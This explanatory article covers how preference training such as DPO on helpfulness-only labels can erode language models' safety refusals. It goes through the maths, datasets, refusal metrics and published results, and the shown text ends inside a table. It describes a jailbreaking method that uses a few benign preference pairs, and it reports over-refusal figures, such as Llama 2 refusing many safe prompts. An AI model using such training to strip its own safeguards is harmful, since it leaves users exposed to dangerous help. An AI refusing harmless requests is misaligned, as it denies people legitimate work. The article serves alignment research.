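# Loss of safety refusals when language models are trained directly on helpfulness preferences

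## What is direct preference training, and where do a model's refusals come from?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate network to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores, while DPO omits the scoring network. DPO has since grown into a family of methods, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) sort in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* by their data, learning set-up, constraints and the model properties they address.

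A refusal is a response that declines a request because fulfilling it would be harmful. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, but later training can undo this. If labellers choose between responses based only on helpfulness, a model trained on their choices may start to answer dangerous requests it used to decline. How much the model's refusals weaken depends on the training method and on what the labellers were judging.

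### Where refusals enter

A chat model is usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses to instructions. Preference training comes last and uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which is marked as better.

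A model can learn refusals during either SFT or preference training. In one well-documented case, SFT produced nearly all of the measured safety before preference training began. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a safety score of 32.7 for Meta's Llama 2 base model and 91.8 for Tülu 2, an openly released model made from Llama 2 by SFT. The score combines a test of toxic writing with a test of refusals, so it is not a pure refusal rate.

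SFT does not automatically produce refusals, though. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, tested an instruction-tuned model from the French company Mistral and found that it complied with even the most unsafe prompts in their set. Mistral then added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started from Alpaca-7B, which was trained on 52,000 instruction-following examples, partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to identical prompts. The training examples probably explain these results, since a model that learns by imitation picks up refusals to the extent that its examples contain them.

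Large developers have also taught refusals during preference training. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both collected safety-related prompts by red-teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that draw harmful output) and used them in their RLHF stage. Röttger and colleagues report that OpenAI found an early version of GPT-4 responded helpfully to unsafe prompts, so the company had to train later versions to refuse. A developer can also get some refusals without any training by using a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. With such an instruction, Mistral's model behaved less unsafely but also began to decline harmless questions.

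### The reward objective and PPO

Preference training needs a way to get from "this answer is better than that one" to a quantity a computer can optimise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

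$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores two points higher, its chance is about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation later uses this property.

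In classic RLHF, developers fit an explicit reward model to the preference pairs. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and training pushes the winner's number above the loser's. The language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses from the model $\pi_\theta$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is normally the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a lower $\beta$ allows larger departures. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the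 penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The standard algorithm for this last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores the finished text. PPO also subtracts a small penalty for each token to which the trained model assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score, and PPO makes tokens more likely when the result exceeds that estimate. To keep training stable, PPO removes the benefit of moving a token's probability too far in one update; Dai and colleagues set that limit at 10%. The process then repeats with new responses. Sampling these responses is slow, and several large networks have to run at the same time.

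### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective. For any reward function, the model that maximises it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. The formula follows from rearranging the objective into $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$. Training can change only the second term, which is zero exactly when the two models agree.

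The exponential makes the optimal model very sensitive to $\beta$. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward one point higher, the optimal model is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the better one at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

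$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written entirely in terms of two language models, with no reward model anywhere. Fitting that expression to the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

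$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, which takes the place of the reward model's score:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols read as follows:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ the dispreferred one (the loser). Together they form a preference pair, and $D$ is the collection of pairs.
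- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $\beta$ is the penalty strength from the original objective.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs, and the minus sign makes the loss small when the model ranks the pairs as the labellers did.

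The language model serves as its own reward model. The implicit reward for a response is positive if the response has become more likely since the start of training, and negative if it has become less likely.

Each training step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The size of the change depends on the pair's weight, which is larger the more the implicit rewards favor the loser. When training starts, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by two, the weight has dropped to about 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

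Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that for any reward function there is an implicit reward of this form that predicts the same choices and leads to the same optimal model. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same goal in theory, but they learn from different data. Ivison and colleagues point out that PPO learns from responses the current model has just written, while DPO learns from a fixed set written earlier, often by other models. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference. Their experiments covered film-review sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and did not measure refusals.

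The DPO loss has no term for harm, so the method can learn about safety only from which response in each pair was preferred. PPO has the same limitation if its reward model was trained on the same labels. The effect on safety therefore depends heavily on the criteria the labellers used.

### What the labels record

Four datasets recur in research on this subject, and their labels mean different things.

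| Dataset | Preference pairs | What the label records | Separate safety label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 160,000 | One choice per pair: for helpfulness in one part, for harm in the other | No |
| Chatbot Arena | 20,465 (2023 release); 34,269 (2024 release) | One overall vote | No |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | Scores for four aspects of quality, plus an overall score | No |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 | Rankings for helpfulness and for safety, plus a combined judgement | Yes |

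HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic, and "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless". *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes how crowdworkers produced its two parts. For the first, they talked with a model and picked the more helpful response. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response, so training a harmless model requires treating that pick as the rejected response. Since every pair in both parts has a preferred and a rejected response, training on the mixture gives a model some pairs that favour compliance and others that favour caution.

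Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers put questions to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. Each vote is a single overall judgement, so if a voter who dislikes being refused picks an unsafe answer over a refusal, no separate label marks that answer as unsafe.

In UltraFeedback, a language model scores each response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not for harm as a separate aspect. Developers can build preference pairs from either the average of those four scores or the overall score. A model described as trained on UltraFeedback may not have learned from the original responses and scores, because researchers often keep only the prompts. For example, in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated five new responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate reward model,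 and kept the best and worst as the pair.

PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, is the dataset designed to keep judgements of helpfulness and safety separate. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected 44,600 prompts, most of them written by language models instructed to produce harmful questions, and had Alpaca models answer them. Annotators, with suggestions from GPT-4, marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 19 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for safety. Many experiments use a smaller edition, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs.

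Two responses can rank differently on helpfulness and safety. Suppose someone asks how to return a pair of shoes for a full refund after wearing them for a month. One response explains how to scrub the soles, reattach the tags and choose a busy hour at the shop. The other declines because this would deceive the shop, and suggests selling the shoes second-hand. The first ranks higher on helpfulness, which the PKU guidelines define by accuracy, information and instruction following, but the second ranks higher on safety. Helpful-only labels ignore safety, so the refusal enters DPO as the dispreferred response, $y_l$, and training lowers its probability.

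According to the annotators' guidelines, "safety often conflicts with the other three dimensions", especially when the question itself is unsafe. But the conflict does not arise in every pair. In one published example, a company wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Annotators judged the response that warned against bribery and recommended a lawyer to be both safer and more helpful than the one that explained the bribe. Dai and colleagues also learned from their annotation team that crowdworkers could struggle with the artificial separation of helpfulness and safety, so they wrote a guide to explain it. Helpful-only labels therefore contain some preference for refusals, and how much varies with the dataset and the annotators.

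### How researchers measure refusals and safety

Much of the work built on PKU-SafeRLHF relies on a cost score, which rates how harmful a response is. The score comes from a cost model, a network that Dai and colleagues trained on the safety labels. Training pushes the score of the more harmful response in a pair above that of the less harmful one, and pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Zero is therefore meant to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, whereas it has no set meaning in an ordinary reward model. Ji and colleagues compared cost scores with human safety grades and found that zero fell close to the line people drew between safe and unsafe.

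The harmless ratio, which some papers call the safety rate, is the share of responses judged safe. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compute it in two ways: as the share of responses with a cost of zero or below, and as the share that GPT-4 rates above five on a ten-point safety scale. They also report "harmlessness", the average cost with its sign reversed, which can look good even when most responses are harmful. For example, if three responses have costs of −9, +1 and +1, the average cost is about −2.3, which is in the safe range, but two of the three responses are harmful.

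Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response, so lower is better. Some papers state the requests plainly, while others rephrase them as jailbreaks, which are designed to get past a model's safety training. Rates from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

A model could score perfectly on all of these by declining every request. Declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal, and the usual test for it is XSTest. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, in ten groups of 25. Examples include questions about where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. They then edited the prompts slightly to make 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process (a running program) into one about killing a person. There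 are fewer unsafe prompts because in four of the groups one unsafe prompt serves as the contrast for two safe ones.

The test separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects and then answers anyway. In 2023 Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partially refused 2%. Kim and colleagues add full and partial refusals to get an over-refusal rate, which would be almost 60% for Llama 2 with the system prompt. They also compute a harmless ratio on the 200 unsafe prompts. A model that does well on those only because it refuses indiscriminately will have a high over-refusal rate on the safe prompts.

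## Why would training on helpfulness weaken refusals?

Helpful-only labels tend to count against refusals because users tend to dislike being refused. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, classified the responses in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their matchups, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. Voters can declare a tie, so the rates need not average 50%. When an ethical refusal faced an ordinary answer, it won only 4% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16% overall, which suggests that the lack of an answer was not the only reason voters disliked ethical refusals.

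Users' behavior provides weaker evidence of the same dislike. Chat models sample their responses at random, so a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such cases in old conversation logs to estimate the effect of the refusal itself. Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

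A dataset built from judgements like these will mark many refusals as the losing response, and DPO makes losing responses less likely. Training on such data can weaken refusals of harmful requests in three ways. Some pairs may reward an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt. Others may penalise refusing a harmless prompt, and the effect may spread to harmful ones. If the data contain no harmful prompts, nothing in the loss preserves the model's behaviour on them.

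### What one update changes

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so training moves the model's weights the opposite way. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the DPO loss as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\,(g_w - g_l)\big], \qquad \omega = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. Their difference pushes the winner up and the loser down, and $\omega$ is the pair's weight, which multiplies both pushes equally. The formula doesn't depend on what the responses mean, so it pushes down a losing refusal in the same way as a losing answer with a factual error.

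The pressure also eases slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair still has about a quarter of its starting weight after the winner's probability has grown relative to the loser's by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Responses can run to hundreds of tokens, so small changes per token can multiply to a factor that large. A model needs a far smaller change to switch from refusing to answering.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, simplify the problem by treating each response as a single token, which makes the effect on all other responses easier to see. The model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In this setting, the DPO update raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves every other score unchanged. The other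 probabilities still change because the total must stay at one.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt 95% of the time, gives one compliant answer 1% of the time and gives other compliant answers the remaining 4%. A preference pair marks that first compliant answer as the winner and the refusal as the loser. If training raises the winner's score by one and lowers the refusal's by one, the refusal drops to about 84% and the winner rises to 6.5%. The other compliant answers rise from 4% to 9.6%, although no labeller compared them with anything.

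In a real network the other scores move too, because the same weights produce all of them. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) breaks down how training on one example changes the model's output on another. The change depends on the model's current predictions, the strength and direction of the training signal, and the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network treats the two examples. The kernel compares the gradients of the two examples and is large when the same weights matter for both. For example, training a network on a handwritten 4 also raises the probability that it labels a similar-looking 9 as a 4. The DPO version has two such terms with opposite signs, so responses that resemble the winner tend to become more likely and those that resemble the loser less likely.

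Ren and Sutherland also describe a "squeezing effect". When training makes a response less likely, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other response the model already considered most likely. The effect is worst when the rejected response was already improbable, which is common when other models wrote the pairs. In their experiments, every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the preferred ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also traces the problem to the preference loss, which does not control where the removed probability goes.

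The wording of the losing refusal therefore probably matters. If the model rarely refuses in those words, making them less likely may simply strengthen its usual response, which on a harmful prompt could be another refusal. If the losing response is the model's own standard refusal, its probability has to shift to other responses, and on a harmful prompt much of the remaining probability is on compliance. Both cases are simplified, because making one refusal less likely also makes similar refusals less likely.

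Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a separate failure that helpfulness labels did not cause. After DPO on safety pairs whose labels favoured refusing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This happened because some pairs contained two responses that were too alike, often both refusals, and training lowered the probability of both.

### Harmful prompts with an unsafe winner

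A model loses refusals most directly when it is trained on preference pairs in which the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) checked how often this happens in two public datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses.

Kumar and colleagues found that the rejected response was safe in 87.2% of 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF, while the preferred response was unsafe in only 6.6%. They kept the 3,969 pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. Together, these figures imply that an unsafe response was preferred to a safe one in about 1.8% of pairs, or roughly 900. The share could be higher in the part of HH-RLHF that crowdworkers labelled for helpfulness, because the published breakdown combines it with the part they labelled for harm.

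Counting unsafe winners can also miss some of the pressure against refusing. In one HH-RLHF pair, the prompt asks for a US senator's home address. The loser politely declines, while the winner is "Sure, what's your question?", which is harmless when read alone. Yet training on this pair makes the model more likely to open agreeably after a harmful request and less likely to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the first token largely determines whether a response will be safe, because the model conditions every later token on it.

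PKU-SafeRLHF has a different problem. Kumar and colleagues looked at 43,452 of its pairs, using the safety labels, and found that 82.2% of the winners were unsafe. The annotators had picked the safer of two responses, but by the same subtraction, both were unsafe in about 82% of pairs. Switching to the helpfulness labels would change the winner in some of those pairs, but it would still be unsafe in all of them.

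Pairs with two unsafe responses train the model to prefer one harmful answer to another, but they do not directly make refusals less likely, because neither response is a refusal. The danger is greater if the developer first fine-tunes the model on the winning responses, as Rafailov and colleagues sometimes do. The model would then learn to imitate mostly unsafe answers before DPO starts, so the reference model would already be more likely to give them.

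Pasch found that voters judged refusals more favourably when the prompt was highly sensitive, for example when it involved illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and engaged with the request. Voters penalise refusals of milder prompts most heavily, so votes on plainly harmful prompts should weaken refusals less than the average figures suggest.

### Harmless prompts with a refusal as the loser

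If a model refuses to answer a harmless question, such as how to kill a Python process, almost any labeller will rightly prefer a response that answers it. Training on these preferences risks teaching the model to refuse less in general.

Lu and colleagues found a strong link between refusals of harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones that look similar. They studied the opposite case, training three small models to refuse by fine-tuning them on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. Afterward, two of the models refused over 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest refused more than 75%. But the models also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that looked dangerous. One model's probability of refusing even ordinary prompts, such as one asking what happens when a hurricane forms, reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

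To see why, Lu and colleagues measured the gradient-based similarity between 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. By this measure, the harmful prompts and their lookalikes were very similar throughout training. They then tried pushing the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and lookalikes apart before teaching it to refuse. This reduced over-refusal and kept most of the safety benefit, so the similarity probably causes at least part of the spread.

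Training on helpfulness labels would instead spread compliance from harmless prompts to harmful ones. The similarity between two prompts is the same in both directions, so there is no obvious reason why only caution would spread. However, Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so a result from DPO would be more relevant.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives an example, although it also concerns learning to refuse. It describes training on safety pairs in which the preferred response was a human-written refusal that the model assigned low probability. This inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other things it had learned. Training on refusals that the model had generated itself, with the help of a system prompt, did not have these side effects. So how far training on refusals affects other behavior depends partly on how likely the model was to produce the example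 responses.

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, presented by Yoon, Jeung and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reported direct evidence that training on a few harmless preference pairs favoring answers over refusals also made models refuse harmful requests less often.

This makes the problem hard to avoid by cleaning the data. A filter that removes harmful prompts and unsafe responses would keep these pairs, because both the question and the winning answer are harmless. Developers also have good reason to want them, since over-refusal makes a model less useful. Lu and colleagues note that earlier methods for reducing over-refusal typically made models worse at declining harmful requests.

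### No harmful prompts in the data

Training can weaken a model's refusals even when the dataset contains only coding questions and essay requests, and none of the responses is a refusal. Such a dataset has no unsafe responses marked as preferred and no refusals marked as rejected.

The DPO loss is an average over the preference pairs, so two models that assign the same probabilities to the responses in those pairs have the same loss, even if one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none. The reference model does not prevent this, because it enters the loss only through the probabilities it assigns to those same responses. $\beta$ does not prevent it either, because it only scales the terms for those pairs. A change in behaviour on any other prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

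Any change on harmful prompts is then a side effect of shared weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that updates from the training pairs may incidentally raise the scores of responses outside the data, and that DPO has no explicit penalty to prevent this. They were discussing safety training, but the argument applies equally to training on helpfulness.

The direction of such a drift is hard to predict. In a pair of coding answers, both responses comply with the request. Training pushes up whatever they share in the winner and pushes it down in the loser, so much of that effect should cancel out. The remaining effect comes from their differences, which might be in accuracy, length or directness. The model may become less cautious elsewhere if labellers consistently prefer direct answers to hedged ones, but refusals could hold steady or even increase if they prefer careful answers. This is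 a weaker reason to expect a loss than the other two, because no pair here has a refusal as the losing response.

PPO may protect refusals better than DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) notes that PPO can train on prompts without labelled responses. The model writes its own responses, and the penalty for diverging from the reference model applies to them. A developer could therefore add harmful prompts to PPO training and have the penalty apply there, whereas DPO can use a prompt only if it comes with a preference pair. The paper also constructs a small counterexample in which DPO favours a response that PPO's penalty would rule out. But PPO's penalty covers only the prompts in its training set, so if those are all coding questions, it does not directly protect refusals either.

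In principle, a developer could test whether drift is to blame by removing every preference pair in which the losing response is a refusal or the winning response is unsafe, then retraining the model and measuring how often it refuses harmful requests. If refusals still fell, the cause could not be pairs that directly penalised refusing or rewarded harm.

### How much protection does β give?

The penalty for diverging from the reference model is meant to preserve what the model learned earlier. The formula for the optimal model shows how well this penalty can preserve refusals when the reward favours compliance.

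Take a reference model that refuses a harmful prompt 95% of the time. Its odds of refusing are 95 to 5, or 19. Suppose the labels record only helpfulness, and that complying earns 0.3 more reward than refusing. The optimal model scales each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the odds become

$$\text{new odds} = 19 \times \exp\!\left(-\frac{0.3}{\beta}\right)$$

| β | Odds are multiplied by | Odds of refusing | Refusal rate |
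|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 19 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 10.4 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.047 | 4.5% |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the model refuses about half the time, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it hardly refuses at all. A value of 0.1 is realistic, since Kumar and colleagues and the *Index SLM Technical Report* both used it.

A reward gap of 0.3 is also small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it means labellers would choose the compliant answer about 57% of the time and the refusal 43%. Chatbot Arena voters chose ethical refusals far less often than that, but ties may explain part of the difference, and many of their prompts were probably not harmful.

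The result in this example is sensitive to the reward gap. With odds of 19 and $\beta = 0.1$, refusals fall below half once the gap exceeds 0.29, just under the original gap of 0.3. A gap of 0.1 would leave the refusal rate at 87%, while a gap of 0.6 would reduce it to 4.5%. If the reference model had refused 99.9% of the time, the optimised model would still refuse 98% of the time with the original gap. Strong earlier safety training can therefore keep refusals high despite a mild preference for compliance, at least at this value of $\beta$.

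The calculation assumes that the reward gap applies to this particular harmful prompt, either because the data contain pairs like it or because the preference has spread from other prompts. It also assumes that all compliant answers earn the same reward, and that all refusals do too. But some answers are more helpful than others, and the exponential increases the probability of the best ones most. Suppose half of the compliant answers (by reference probability) earn no more than a refusal and half earn 0.6 more. The average gap is still 0.3, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the refusal rate falls to 8.6% instead of 49%. Variation among refusals would raise the refusal rate in the same way, so a few refusals that labellers found especially useful could keep it from falling as far.

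The example also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the fitted reward gap is 0.3. Real training may stop well short of the optimum. It may also widen the gap beyond 0.3, because preference datasets often have only one vote per pair. If 100 people judged the same pair and 57 preferred compliance, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 0.3. With a single vote for compliance, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, and at any value of $\beta$ it approaches its minimum only as the refusal's probability goes to zero. Conflicting votes on similar prompts or early stopping can limit the gap, but the penalty in the DPO loss does not do so alone.

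The numbers in the table describe the best solution to the objective that DPO shares with PPO, so they aren't specific to DPO. Any method, including PPO, that solved this objective exactly with the same rewards, reference model and $\beta$ would also refuse 49% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. If refusals fall by different amounts under two methods trained on the same labels, the difference must come from how the methods estimate the reward, how close they get to the optimum, or what they do on prompts and responses that the labels don't cover.

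## How much refusal is lost, and on which preference data?

### The same pairs with different labels

Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by training one model twice on the same dataset and changing only which response counted as the winner. The dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, has separate rankings for helpfulness and safety. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on it, then used the resulting SFT model as the starting point and the reference model for every DPO run. DPO-HELPFUL followed the helpfulness rankings, and DPO-HARMLESS followed the safety rankings. Both ran for three epochs at $\beta = 0.1$.

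DPO-HELPFUL had a harmless ratio of 14.5% on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, meaning that 29 of its responses passed as safe. DPO-HARMLESS had a ratio of 81.5%, or 163 responses. DPO-HELPFUL refused none of the 250 safe prompts, while DPO-HARMLESS fully or partially refused 4% of them.

A score as low as 14.5% shows a loss only if the SFT model scored higher, and Kim and colleagues give no XSTest score for that model. They did score it on 798 prompts from the PKU test set, using both the cost model and GPT-4.

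| Model | Harmless ratio, PKU prompts (cost model) | Harmless ratio, PKU prompts (GPT-4) | Harmless ratio, XSTest unsafe prompts (GPT-5.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.5% | 53.0% | – |
| DPO-HELPFUL | 37.6% | 43.4% | 14.5% |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 75.7% | 83.8% | 81.5% |

About half of the SFT model's responses were already harmful before it was trained on helpfulness labels. When five human annotators rated its responses to 100 of the prompts, they judged only 43% safe. Training on helpfulness labels lowered the share of safe responses by a further 8 to 10 percentage points. The number of safe responses fell from 363 to 300 (17%) when the cost model judged them, and from 423 to 346 (18%) when GPT-4 did.

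Training on the safety labels added about 30 points. The gap between the two DPO models on these prompts therefore comes mostly from DPO-HARMLESS becoming safer, with only a fifth to a quarter due to DPO-HELPFUL becoming less safe. If helpfulness training removed the same proportion of safe responses on XSTest, the SFT model would have scored only about 18% there.

The harmless ratio may understate the damage, though, because it ignores how harmful the unsafe responses are. The average cost rose from 0.77 for the SFT model to 2.23 for DPO-HELPFUL. If the net 63 responses that went from safe to unsafe accounted for the whole rise, the cost of each would have had to increase by about 18 points. That is a very large increase on a scale where even a model with 97% safe responses averages about −6. Many responses that were already unsafe probably became more harmful too, for example by giving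 more detail.

The direction of the change also depends somewhat on the judge's instructions. Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare the harmlessness of DPO-HELPFUL's responses with that of the SFT model's, using three sets of instructions. DPO-HELPFUL lost more often than it won under two of them (40% against 17%, and 42% against 34%), but won slightly more often than it lost under the third (28% against 23%).

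The loss may be modest partly because the helpfulness labels in this dataset don't always favour complying with harmful requests. In one prompt, someone asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. Kim and colleagues note that annotators often labelled responses that decline and suggest ways to calm down as more helpful than ones that explain how to do it. Labels that defined helpfulness strictly as doing what the user asked would train more strongly against refusals.

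Pairs whose preferred response was unsafe probably caused most of the loss that did occur. When Kim and colleagues removed those pairs and kept the helpfulness labels on the rest, the trained model's harmless ratio was 49.8% as measured by the cost model, slightly above the SFT model's.

### Helpfulness data, safety data and a mixture

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, compared Mistral-7B models trained with DPO on different datasets. Their opening example uses two prompts, one asking for a Python loop and the other asking whether cocaine or heroin feels better. The model trained only on helpfulness data wrote the code but answered the drug question with harmful content. The model trained only on safety data failed to write the code. A third model, trained on a simple mixture of the two datasets, could fail in both ways.

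Their measurements support the example. They prompted the models with three sets of requests designed to draw out harmful content and used a classifier to judge the responses. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares responses with those of a strong baseline.

| Data used for DPO | Harmless responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 62.9% | 11.0 |
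| Safety only | 96.9% | 4.3 |
| Both, simply mixed | 39.7% | 14.7 |

The low score for the mixture is surprising, since adding safety pairs should have made the model safer than one trained on helpfulness alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that with a simple mixture, the model learns more from the helpfulness data. Another reason could be that the safer response in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair is often still unsafe, as Kumar and colleagues found. This cannot fully explain the low score, however, because Zhang and colleagues got their safest model by training only on pairs from that dataset.

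The compared models also differ in more than their preference data. The helpfulness-only model was Zephyr-7B, a public release, whereas Zhang and colleagues' own SFT stage included safety data. They give no score for either SFT model, so the table does not show how much safety DPO removed.

The models' ability to recognise harm barely changed. All three scored between 56% and 59% on multiple-choice-style tests about bias, ethics and toxicity. The safety-only model scored lowest, even though it gave the fewest harmful responses. The models differed in how often they complied with harmful requests, which a test of knowledge about ethics would not have measured.

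### A model that already refused

Researchers can measure a loss of safety only if they start with a model that is already safe. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues started with the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, which had a safety score of 91.8. They ran DPO on it separately with 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback, and tested every resulting model the same way. The table lists the datasets from lowest to highest safety score, along with each model's instruction-following score.

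| Preference data | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 |
| Orca Pairs | AI | 12,859 | 90.5 | 46.2 |
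| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 91.5 | 46.1 |
| PRM800k (mathematics) | People | 6,949 | 91.9 | 43.4 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspects | AI | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
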